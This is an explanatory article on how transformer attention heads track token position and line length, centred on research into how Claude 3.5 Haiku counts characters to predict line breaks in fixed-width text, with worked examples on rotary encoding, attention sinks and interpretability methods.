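# How transformer attention heads track position and line length in text

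## What a language model sees of a line, and what an attention head computes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most current ones are transformers, in which components called attention heads copy information from earlier places in the text to later ones. Some of these heads track position, such as how many words back something is, how many characters the current line holds so far, or how much room remains before the margin. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network, have worked out in some detail how a few of these heads function. The most complete account explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, breaks lines in text with a fixed line width.

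### The fixed-width task

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, built their test texts from ordinary prose. They stripped out every newline, chose a width, and put newlines back at the last word boundary that kept each line within it. They did this for widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. At 40 characters, the Gettysburg Address opens with these two lines:

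```
Four score and seven years ago our⏎
fathers brought forth on this continent,⏎
```

The third line runs from "a new nation" to "and", the fourth from "dedicated" to "all", and the fifth begins with "men".

A person sees the right margin at once. The model's input has no margin. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often a word or part of a word, and passes on only their index numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that tokenizers typically merge a space onto the front of the word that follows it. A less common word may therefore be one token after a space and two tokens without one, which is the situation of any word at the start of a line. Here is a plausible split of the first two lines, followed by the same tokens as index numbers (invented for the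 illustration):

```
Four| score| and| seven| years| ago| our|⏎|fathers| brought|
 forth| on| this| continent|,|⏎

812 4071 29 3308 674 2190 415 10 7756 3921 6640 33 57 8214 4 10
```

The number 10 stands for the newline and 29 for "and" with its space. The number 29 does not reflect its token's length of four characters. Counting tokens doesn't give an accurate line length either. In this split, the first two lines have seven tokens each, not counting the newline, but are 34 and 40 characters long. The archival version of the paper (2026) gives an average token length of about 4.5 characters, so seven tokens would suggest a line of 31 or 32 characters. For the second line, that estimate is too low by more than the length of a typical word.

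To place a newline, the model needs three quantities: the character count, the line width, and the length of the next word, which it has yet to predict. The character count is the number of characters since the last newline, including those of the current token. The line width is the maximum number of characters the document allows per line. Subtracting the count from the width gives the number of characters remaining. If the next word and the space before it need more characters than remain, the right prediction is a newline. After "this" in the second line, the count is 29 and 11 characters remain, which is exactly the length of " continent,". After "our" in the first line, only 6 characters remain and " fathers" needs 8, so a newline comes next.

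Gurnee and colleagues show how the next word affects line breaking with two prompts wrapped at 50 characters. One ends with "element with atomic number 50, also called", and the other has 13 in place of 50. Both lines are 42 characters long, which leaves room for eight more. "Tin" fits because it needs four characters, including the space before it, but "aluminum" needs nine, so the line must break. Predicting the break correctly therefore requires identifying the element as well as counting characters.

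### Inferring the width from earlier lines

No token specifies the line width, and a single line is not enough to determine it. The width is at least the length of a finished line, because the last word of that line fit. It is less than the combined length of that line, a space and the first word of the next line, because that word did not fit. The calculation below applies these bounds to the Gettysburg passage, assuming that the document breaks a line only when the next word does not fit.

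| Line | Characters | Word that did not fit | Bounds from this line | Bounds from all lines so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | fathers (7) | 34 to 41 | 34 to 41 |
| 2 | 40 | a (1) | 40 to 41 | 40 to 41 |
| 3 | 39 | dedicated (9) | 39 to 48 | 40 to 41 |
| 4 | 37 | men (3) | 37 to 40 | 40 |

Even a reader who drew every possible inference could not tell whether "continent," fits on the second line. The word takes the line to 40 characters, and at that point the reader knows only that the width is between 34 and 41. By the end of the third line, the reader has narrowed the width to 40 or 41 and can predict the break, because "dedicated" would take the line to 49 characters. The reader can't rule out 41 until the fourth break.

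Gurnee and colleagues left open how close Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to this ideal inference and studied how the model approximately uses the length of each preceding line. They also note complications not shown in the table, including punctuation, tokenization, and source documents in variable-width fonts, where pixels would be a better measure of line length than characters.

### Why models learn to do this

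Fixed-width text is common in language models' training data. Source code, chat logs, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings all contain it. Every line of it ends in a newline, and even small models learn to predict these newlines.

An early sign that language models learn to predict line breaks in fixed-width text came from work on a different question. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues conjectured that models acquire their abilities in discrete units, and looked for such units in the smallest model of Pythia, an open family of transformers. This model has 70 million parameters, 19 million of them outside the embedding tables. They took 10,000 tokens that it predicted correctly with a loss below 0.1 nats, which corresponds to a probability above 90 percent, and left out those it could have predicted by copying a phrase from earlier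 in the text. For each remaining token they computed the gradient of the loss, which measures how strongly and in which direction each parameter affects that prediction. Two predictions with similar gradients probably rely on the same mechanism. Sorting the tokens by this similarity produced groups that each reflected a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Gurnee and colleagues point to one group that consists of newlines in fixed-width text.

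Michaud and colleagues set the number of groups at 400 in advance, so the result doesn't show how line-breaking ranks among a model's skills. They also call the method "neither very principled nor scalable", and they stress that a cluster gives examples of a skill without explaining its mechanism. The cluster does show that a very small model places some of these newlines with high confidence.

Gurnee and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku adapts to every line width from 15 to 150 characters and predicts newlines at the correct positions with high probability by the third line. They measured its accuracy on 200 prose sequences at widths from 20 to 140. Even if the model had the width exactly right, it would still make some errors because it can be wrong about the next word. The bounds in the Gettysburg example also first suffice at the third line, but one passage is weak evidence that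 the model narrows down the width in the same way.

### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer first converts each token's index number into a vector, the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads that work in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every token position separately. The heads and the MLP add their output to the vector they read instead of overwriting it.

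Elhage and colleagues call the running sum at each position the residual stream. At any layer, it is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, whereas a single head often works with 64 or 128. Heads can therefore write into different subspaces of the stream without disturbing one another, and what one head writes stays there until a later component removes it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities of the next token. If a model keeps a character count for use in later layers, it has to store the count as some pattern in the residual stream.

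The embedding of a token carries no information about its neighbours, and the MLPs work on one position at a time. Only attention heads move information between positions. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The attention weight from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

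$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions of the query and key vectors. The function that turns the matching scores into weights is the softmax. It makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to one. The sum stops at $i$ because a language model may look only at the current token and those before it. With the weights in hand, the head averages the values and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix:

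$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

The vector $h_i$ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position $i$.

Written this way, a head has two parts. The query and key matrices form its QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. They appear only in the score, $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$. The value and output matrices form its OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends somewhere. They appear only in the product $W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the independence of the two circuits with a thought experiment. If we run a model with only attention layers, record all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights frozen, its output scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. All the nonlinear behaviour therefore comes from the choice of where to attend.

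In line-breaking, where a head attends doesn't by itself determine what it writes. A QK circuit might direct a head to the last newline only when the line is nearly full. The OV circuit determines what the head then passes to later layers, and could write "few characters remain" or copy something else from the newline's vector. Because the outputs of all the heads in a layer add up, several heads can each supply part of an estimate that no single head supplies.

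Nothing in the formula depends on how far apart $i$ and $j$ are. Models get that dependence from a separate position encoding, often the rotary scheme, which makes the match between a query and a key depend on the distance between them. This distance is measured in tokens, so converting it to characters requires another mechanism.

### The attention sink

Since the weights add up to one, a head must always attend to something. If a newline has a score of 3 and the four tokens after it have a score of 0, their exponentials are about 20.1 and 1, so the newline gets 83 percent of the attention and the other tokens about 4 percent each. If one of the four instead matches the query with a score of 6, it gets 95 percent and the newline drops to 5 percent. The newline in this example is an attention sink, a token that a head attends to by default when nothing else matches.

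The sink is usually the first token of the whole text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites heads that give this token 20 to 50 percent of their attention, even when it is a meaningless start marker. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the largest share in 98 percent of heads. The survey defines a sink as a token that receives a large share of attention but contributes little to the task relative to that share.

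The standard explanation is that attention weights must add up to one, and an experiment in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) fits it. It compared two models of 160 million parameters, one of which had a dedicated sink token in every training sample. Heads throughout that model concentrated on the sink token, which was enough by itself to keep predictions satisfactory on long streams, while the ordinary model needed several tokens to do the same. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a remedy that follows from the same explanation. Adding a constant to the denominator of the softmax lets all the weights shrink towards zero, so no token has to receive the leftover weight.

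A sink doesn't have to be at the start of the text. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), punctuation tokens can become local sinks. In the line-breaking heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the last newline acts as a sink, and it is useful because it marks where the character count starts.

A name such as "counting head" or "boundary head" describes one job that a head does on one kind of text, and the head may do other things too. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads in the open model Mistral-7B, excluding attention sinks, by the operation it seems to serve. Most heads in that model do a mixture of things, and for the median head, the leading operation accounts for less than a quarter of the attention counted.

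### Probes, features and interventions

To find a quantity such as the character count inside a model, researchers often begin with a linear probe. They record the residual stream at many tokens, with the true count for each, and fit a linear regression that predicts the count $y$ from the vector. The usual measure of success is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average count. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe does no better than always answering with the average. A high value shows that the information is in the vector. The model itself may never use it.

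Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. If the average vectors for 150 character counts vary almost entirely along a few directions, the model represents the count in a small subspace, and one can plot the curve they form there.

Unlike both of these methods, sparse dictionary learning does not need someone to name the quantity first. It trains a second network to rebuild the model's activations as sums of a few directions from a very large dictionary, and each direction is a feature. Many features are active for one recognisable property of the input, such as a position between 35 and 55 characters into a line. The dictionary that Gurnee and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 10 million features.

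Interventions test whether the model depends on what these methods find. In an ablation, researchers delete a component, or a subspace of the activations, and measure which predictions get worse. A fair test also deletes a random subspace of the same size for comparison, because almost any deletion makes predictions slightly worse. Patching is a more specific test that replaces an activation with one from another input, or with an average over many inputs, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. For example, researchers can replace an activation near the end of a full line with the average activation for a line of 20 characters. If the model reads its character count from that activation, the probability of a newline should fall even though the text is the same.

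## Attention heads that track position in tokens

The simplest position-tracking head attends a fixed number of tokens back, whatever those tokens are. The most familiar example is the previous-token head, which puts most of its attention on the token just before the current one.

Previous-token heads matter mainly because later heads use their output. Suppose a text introduces Ada Lovelace and reaches "Ada" again some pages later. At the first "Lovelace", a previous-token head wrote into the residual stream that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer can look for a position whose preceding token matches the current one. It finds "Lovelace" and copies it forward as the likely next word. Interpretability researchers call this later head an induction head. It depends on the previous-token head because the embedding of "Lovelace" contains no information about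 the word before it. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the circuit as a forwarding head followed by a feature-matching head.

### How rotary encoding selects a distance

In the attention formula of the previous section, two identical tokens get the same score at any distance. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families use, breaks the tie by rotating queries and keys before the head compares them. It splits a query of $d$ dimensions into $d/2$ pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $i$, the arrow in plane $\ell$ turns through an angle of $i\theta_\ell$, where the frequency $\theta_\ell$ is a fixed number of radians per token. Keys turn in the same way. If both tokens sit ten places later in the text, both arrows turn by the same extra amount and the angle between them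 doesn't change. The score therefore depends on position only through the distance $\Delta = i - j$:

$$s(\Delta) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{d/2} A_\ell \cos(\theta_\ell \Delta + \varphi_\ell)$$

The amplitude $A_\ell$ is the length of the query's arrow times the length of the key's. The phase $\varphi_\ell$ is the angle between the two arrows before any rotation. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) derives an equivalent expression by writing each pair of numbers as a length and an angle.

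The phases determine which distance gets the highest score. A cosine peaks when its angle is zero, so a head that should attend $r$ tokens back needs $\varphi_\ell = -\theta_\ell r$ in every plane. At distance $r$ all the cosines equal 1, and at other distances they do not all equal 1. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that for every nonzero query and every distance there is a key whose score peaks at that distance. They construct the key by turning each of the query's arrows through the angle that the rotation will later undo.

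Here is the calculation for a head that should attend one token back, first with a single frequency of 1 radian per token and then with a second frequency of 0.3. Both amplitudes are 1.

| Distance in tokens | Frequency 1 | Frequency 0.3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
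| 7 | 0.96 | −0.23 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

With one frequency, the head scores distances 7 and 1 almost equally, because an arrow that turns 1 radian per token completes a full turn every 6.28 tokens. The slower frequency removes this false match because its cosine is −0.23 at distance 7, which lowers the sum of the two cosines to 0.73, compared with a peak of 2.

Adding the second frequency has a large effect on attention. Suppose the text has nine tokens, at distances 0 to 8, and the amplitudes are set so that the top score is 10 for both heads. The single-frequency head gives 56 percent of its attention to the previous token and 38 percent to the token at distance 7. The two-frequency head gives 86 percent to the previous token and only 0.2 percent to the token at distance 7. It also gives about 7 percent to each of the tokens at distances 0 and 2, because the slow frequency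 barely separates neighbours. Fast frequencies distinguish neighbouring positions, and slower ones rule out repeats further away. Two frequencies still aren't enough for a long text, since the sum rises back to 1.98 at distance 64. Real heads have more frequencies, with 128 per head in Gemma 7B and 64 in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

The original argument for rotary encoding was that it makes attention decay with distance. Barbero and colleagues showed that this depends on the unrealistic assumption that every entry of every query and key is the same number. If the entries are instead random draws from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance, so it does not decay.

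Barbero and colleagues then looked at which frequencies Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, relies on. In standard RoPE the frequencies run from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. For each frequency, they measured the average length of the query and key arrows over ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer the slow frequencies had by far the longest arrows. The model used the fast ones mostly in the first and last layers, and in the first layer two of the sixteen heads accounted for most of that use. Head 8 is a previous-token head, and head 5 attends to the current token. The researchers don't know what head 5 is for and suggest that it may be a training "bug".

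This division makes sense given the cosine formula. A frequency of 1/10,000 takes 10,000 tokens to turn an arrow by one radian, so it hardly affects the score over ordinary distances, and a head can use it to match meanings wherever they occur. A frequency of 1 misaligns the arrows after a single token. One head in Gemma seems to use both fast and slow frequencies. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start of the text, its attention sink. Barbero and colleagues think that the fast frequencies detect the neighbouring apostrophe and that a slow band keeps attention on the start of the text the rest of the time.

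They also proved that a head without any position encoding can't implement a previous-token pattern. In their counterexample, where a token repeats, both copies have the same key in the first layer, so the head can't prefer the nearer one. Rotation lets the head prefer the nearer copy as sharply as one likes, up to a fixed text length. The proof sets all queries and keys equal and turns the queries back by one token's worth of rotation, which is the choice of phases in the example above. The previous-token heads in Gemma look much like this construction.

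Arrow length is only indirect evidence, because it limits how much a frequency can contribute to a score without showing that the contribution matters. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of 2 billion parameters with a quarter of the frequencies missing. Removing the slowest quarter slightly improved perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) on one dataset, from 4.463 to 4.441, and left it almost unchanged on another. Removing the fastest quarter left perplexity almost unchanged on the first dataset, at 4.459, and raised it slightly on the second, from 6.443 to 6.468. So the model without the fastest frequencies did about as well overall as the full model. It may have built its positional heads from the next-fastest frequencies, or these heads may matter little to average prediction error.

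### The slash pattern

If we draw a head's attention as a grid, with a row for each attending token and a column for each attended token, a fixed-distance head produces a diagonal line. Cheng and colleagues call this a slash pattern and searched for it in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They counted a head if it gave, on average, at least a tenth of its attention to the token at one fixed distance. They used 500 long prompts cut to 6,000 tokens, and left out the first four positions because of attention sinks. All three models had such heads, at distances from 0 to 4.

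When the prompts were replaced with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, most of the heads kept more than half of their original attention to the chosen distance, and many increased it. This is strong evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on sensible text.

The amplitudes and phases in the formula have to be nearly the same for every pair of tokens, but they depend on the queries and keys, which normally vary with the words. Cheng and colleagues' first condition is therefore that the queries and keys, before rotation, all point in nearly the same direction. In each model's slash heads, a single direction accounted on average for over 90 percent of the squared size of the queries, the keys or both. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, this happens because the token embeddings all lean towards a common axis, which the head's weights pick out. In Qwen, it happens because the model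 adds a large constant to its queries and keys.

The second condition is that the fast and medium frequencies dominate. Besides measuring arrow lengths, Cheng and colleagues tested this by stopping the rotation in six frequencies at a time, taken from the fast, medium or slow third, and recomputing the attention. The slash pattern weakened most without the fast frequencies, somewhat less without the medium ones and least without the slow ones. This shows that trained heads use these frequencies, which is compatible with Barbero's finding that a model trained without some of them can still work.

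A mathematical analysis in the same paper shows that the two conditions are enough for a previous-token head to emerge in training. The analysis covers a two-layer model with most of its weights fixed in advance, and it assumes that the cosines sum to nearly a single spike, as they start to do in the table above. The first layer learns to attend one token back and the second learns to match features, so together they form an induction circuit. It is unclear how well this describes training in a model with dozens of layers.

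Cheng and colleagues also found weaker slashes in Llama and Qwen at distances of 500 tokens or more. One of them, at 937 tokens, has an average attention of about 0.001.

If the keys are constant while the queries vary, the head still attends by distance, but the distance it attends to most strongly can depend on the current token. A particular token could then make the head attend a certain number of places back.

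### Positional and symbolic scores

Many heads attend partly by distance and partly by content. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, proposed a way to measure the mixture. Write $s(x, j)$ for the score that the current token gives to the vector $x$ at position $j$. Now shuffle the earlier tokens with a permutation $\pi$. For every position $j$ and every shuffle, the definitions are:

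$$\text{positional: } s(x_{\pi(j)}, j) = s(x_j, j) \qquad \text{symbolic: } s(x_j, \pi(j)) = s(x_j, j)$$

An attention head is positional if it gives the same positions the same scores, whichever tokens occupy them (invariance). It is symbolic if each score moves with its token (equivariance). Both definitions describe how a head behaves on a particular input, so the same head may act positionally on one text and symbolically on another.

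A head can have both the symbolic and the positional property only if it gives every earlier token the same score. By the symbolic property, we can move token $j$ to position $k$ without changing its score. By the positional property, we can then replace it with token $k$, and the score at that position stays the same. Tokens $j$ and $k$ must therefore have equal scores. Urrutia and colleagues prove that the closer a real head comes to having both properties, the less its scores can vary.

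A trained head is scored by dividing a prompt into blocks, swapping two of them, and comparing the average attention at the two places before and after the swap. The positional score is the cosine similarity of the two pairs of averages. If the places had 0.9 and 0.1 before the swap and still have 0.9 and 0.1 after it, this score is 1. The symbolic score reverses the first pair before comparing, so here it is the similarity of (0.1, 0.9) with (0.9, 0.1), which is 0.22. A head with 0.5 in both places scores 1 on both measures, so two high scores indicate evenly spread attention rather than a combination of positional and symbolic behavior. The final scores average over many swaps, with more weight on swaps between blocks with very unequal attention.

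They applied this to Gemma-2-2b-it with a prompt that lists 256 people and their favourite colours and then asks about one of them. Heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers symbolic. When they split each head by frequency, slow frequencies behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally. The fastest often scored high on both, meaning they spread attention evenly. This seems to conflict with the previous-token heads in Gemma 7B, which rely on those fastest frequencies. The reason may be that the measure averages over blocks about as long as a sentence such as "Bob likes the color Blue". A 1-radian frequency makes about one full turn over that many tokens, so the average would hide a preference for one token within the block.

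Urrutia and colleagues tested the link between frequency and behaviour by training tiny models, each with one head and one frequency. Models with a slow frequency failed to fetch the symbol at a given position, and those with a fast frequency failed to find a given symbol wherever it was.

These scores require running a model on text. Bento (2026) tries to avoid this in a workshop abstract, *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*. Bento takes the product of a head's query and key matrices, inserts the rotation for distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 tokens and so on, and measures how much the product changes relative to its unrotated size. Bento calls the average squared change $\rho$. If $\rho$ is zero, the head gives the same attention scores at all the sampled distances for any input.

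In four open models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the heads with low $\rho$ tended to be the induction heads. The rank correlation between $\rho$ and a standard test of induction was between −0.55 and −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads in each model were all in the lowest 30 percent by $\rho$. This fits the account of induction above, since an induction head matches content at any distance. But $\rho$ measures what a head's weights allow it to do, and a head with a high value may still ignore position. Bento compared $\rho$ only with induction, so it is still unknown whether a high $\rho$ would pick out previous-token heads. The slash-pattern results give some reason to doubt it, because the weight matrices there looked ordinary by themselves, and the nearly constant queries and keys arose from how the weights act on the model's actual activations.

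### Following numbers and following letters

Existing models don't show how positional heads develop or what they compute together. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, studied this in a transformer small enough to inspect completely, with 12 layers of one head each. They trained one copy on a number task and another on a letter task. Each task had 480,000 sequences of 17 tokens, and the model had to predict only the final answer.

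In the number task, a sequence starts with letters and ends with numbers. The last number is how many places the model must go back. If it lands on another number, it goes back again by that many places, until it reaches a letter. This takes one to four hops. In the letter task, each token is a pair. The second letter of the last pair matches the first letter of an earlier pair, and the model follows these matches until it reaches a pair made of a letter and a number. Only the number task requires the model to track position, because it can solve the letter task by matching symbols.

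One might expect the model to walk back through the numbers from the end. It mostly works the other way round. In each of the early layers, every token that holds a number looks back by that many places. If it finds a letter there, it copies the letter, and otherwise it stays as it is. Urrutia and colleagues call this operation Index. Here is a shortened two-hop example, made up for illustration:

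```
Input                  k n c r 3 2 4 1 2
After one Index step   k n c r n r c 1 2
After two Index steps  k n c r n r c c c
```

The final 2 points to the 4, which points to "c". In the first step, the 4 becomes "c", while the final 2 does not change because the position it points to still holds a number. In the second step, that position holds "c", so the final 2 becomes "c" too. The answer moves one hop per layer towards the end of the sequence, and the remaining layers preserve it.

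A head can implement Index with constant keys, as described above. All the keys point the same way, and a query from the number $m$ has the phase that makes the score peak at distance $m$. With one frequency $\theta$, the score is $\cos((\Delta - m)\theta)$. Urrutia and colleagues proved that one layer can implement Index in this way, and that a purely symbolic head can't. The trained model's queries and keys look similar to this construction when plotted in the plane of the most important frequency. The frequencies also fit the construction. Their average, weighted by contribution, was between 0.87 and 1 radian per token in the first four layers of the number model, and around 0.005 from the sixth layer on. In the letter model, it was below 0.1 in every layer.

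The number model learned one-hop sequences first, then two, three and four hops. Its positional heads appeared one after another, and each additional hop needs one more Index step. The letter model learned all four lengths almost at once. According to Urrutia and colleagues, this is because all four lengths depend on the symbolic head in the last layer, which developed last. In both models, accuracy reached its maximum only once the heads' scores were clearly positional or clearly symbolic. This match in timing is suggestive, but it comes from one training run per task, and the team didn't disable heads to test it.

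### Why positional heads fail sooner on longer inputs

A head attends to the right token only if that token's score is clearly higher than the next best. Urrutia and colleagues calculated how big this gap can be for their single-frequency constructions. For Index on a text of $n$ tokens, it is at most

$$\min\left(1 - \cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right)$$

The first term is the gap to the neighbouring token, which is tiny when the frequency is slow. The second term comes from fitting more positions onto the same circle. If the circle is cut into $n$ equal arcs, two of any $n+1$ angles must share an arc, so some distance brings the arrow back to within $2\pi/n$ of where it started, however fast the frequency.

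The gap shrinks much more slowly in the letter task than in Index. The letter task's construction gives each of the eight letters its own direction, an eighth of a turn apart, and position shifts these directions only slightly. With the trained letter model's frequency of 0.0027, the limit on the gap falls from 0.26 at 17 tokens to 0.13 at 100. For Index, it falls from 0.07 to 0.002.

The experiment agrees with the prediction. Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the inputs by inserting irrelevant symbols before the part that contains the answer. The letter model stayed above 90 percent accuracy at up to 850 tokens, about fifty times the length it had trained on, while the number model barely generalized to longer inputs. The bound doesn't fully explain this failure, because the trained heads have many frequencies and, as the worked example shows, a second frequency can remove a false match.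 Training never required the number model to arrange its frequencies to rule out matches beyond 17 tokens.

They also gave one-hop versions of the tasks to three commercial models, with reasoning turned off. The table shows percent accuracy by number of symbols to search.

| Model | Numbers: 12 | 32 | 100 | Letters: 12 | 32 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98 | 45 | 8 | 96 | 99 | 85 |
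| GPT 5.5 | 55 | 23 | 7 | 87 | 96 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40 | 15 | 6 | 92 | 88 | 86 |

I would be a mistake to read too much into these figures.

The researchers kept only models that scored at least 85 percent on letters at a length of 16 and set no minimum score for numbers, so the selection favoured the letter task. Longer inputs can also require larger counts. Nobody outside the companies can inspect these models' heads, so the results are consistent with the theory but don't show that positional heads are the cause.

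### Recovering an absolute position

Rotary scores depend on the distance between two tokens, so they don't directly give a token's absolute position, such as 57th in the text. Models have other ways to obtain it. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learns a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's embedding. These vectors trace a helix along their three main directions of variation. Neighbouring positions have similar vectors, and roughly the same rotation and shift turns each vector into the next. A QK circuit can use that regularity to match each token with its predecessor. GPT-2 also has position-sensitive neurons in its MLPs, which are active mainly in certain stretches of the text.

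A model can in principle recover position without any positional encoding, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Barbero and colleagues credit Kazemnejad and colleagues with proving this. If a head gives all $n$ tokens so far the same score, each gets a weight of $1/n$. Suppose the head's OV circuit writes something only for one anchor token, such as the first. The head's output is then a fixed vector multiplied by $1/n$, which is half its full size at the second token and a tenth at the tenth. A later MLP can convert that size into a position.

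Barbero and colleagues object that the proof relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that a large enough network can do the conversion but not that a network of practical size can. Precision is also a problem because the differences in $1/n$ shrink as $n$ grows. The value drops by 0.17 from the second token to the third, but by only 0.0001 from the 100th to the 101st. The method therefore works better over short stretches, such as a single line with the last newline as its anchor.

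### Why a token position is not a column

Token distances and absolute positions don't determine a line's character count. The 57th token of a text can fall anywhere in a line, and each token in a line is a different distance from the last newline, so a head that always attends the same number of tokens back will usually miss the newline.

The first two Gettysburg lines have the same number of tokens but different lengths, so even an exact count of tokens since the newline isn't enough for a model to break lines at the right column. The model has to take the length of each token into account.

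## How Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count of a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku takes token length into account. Within its first few layers, the residual stream at each token contains an estimate of the character count. Gurnee and colleagues didn't find this estimate on their first attempt, which used the standard tools.

### Finding the circuit

The researchers began with probes and patching, partly to test whether they could do without dictionary features. They made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Some probes targeted a mixture of the current position and the line width, which the model keeps separate. The researchers also didn't expect the width to be present only at newline tokens. Their first probes were linear regressions, which look for a quantity along a single direction.

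Gurnee and colleagues found better candidates with sparse dictionary learning. Their dictionary is a crosscoder, which covers many layers at once. Separate dictionaries for each layer list the same feature repeatedly, because the residual stream carries information forward. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give a hypothetical case in which a model combines two features into a third over a few layers, and separate dictionaries would list 13 features where an ideal crosscoder would list three. Gurnee and colleagues used the "weakly causal" variant, in which each feature reads from one layer and helps to rebuild the activations of that layer and all later ones. Lindsey and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and warn that the crosscoder's simpler causal picture probably differs from how the underlying model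 works.

The next step was an attribution graph, which shows how features affect one another on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph with a node for each active feature, input token and likely output, and an edge for each direct effect. The weight of an edge is the activation of the source feature multiplied by a connection weight. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so they show which earlier features contributed most. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains.

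Gurnee and colleagues made such a graph for the prompt about the element with atomic number 13, where " aluminum" is one character too long for the line. On the prompt's last word, "called", two active features corresponded to positions roughly 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters into a line. Together with features for the width of the previous line, they activated features for the distance to the limit. These distance features and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" then activated a late feature, which is active when the next word would overrun the line. This late feature raised the probability of a newline, lowered that of "aluminum", and influenced the prediction more than any other feature in the graph.

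The team first saw dozens of features related to newlines, but couldn't tell how they differed by reading the texts that activated them. They could distinguish and label the features only after running them on the synthetic wrapped texts, where they knew the character count and line width at every token.

### Why the graph needs queries and keys

Ameisen and colleagues compute their graphs with the attention weights frozen at their values on the prompt. This makes the effect of one feature on another linear, but leaves out why a head attended where it did. The graphs therefore include OV circuits but omit QK circuits.

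An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns can leave out the interesting part of an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". A frozen graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how a head selected that token. The same problem arises in line-breaking. If a head attends to the last newline only when the line is nearly full, the character count affects the output through the head's query, and a frozen graph shows only what the head copied from the newline.

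Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part by splitting the attention score into pairs of features. Suppose the residual stream at the current token is a sum of features with activations $f_a$ and directions $u_a$, and the stream at an earlier token is a sum with activations $g_b$ and directions $w_b$. Leaving aside a constant and the part that the dictionary fails to rebuild, the score before scaling is

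$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\; u_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K w_b$$

Each term is the contribution of a pair of features, one at the current token and one at the earlier token. A hundred active features at each token give 10,000 terms, which researchers can sort by size. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so they know which heads to examine.

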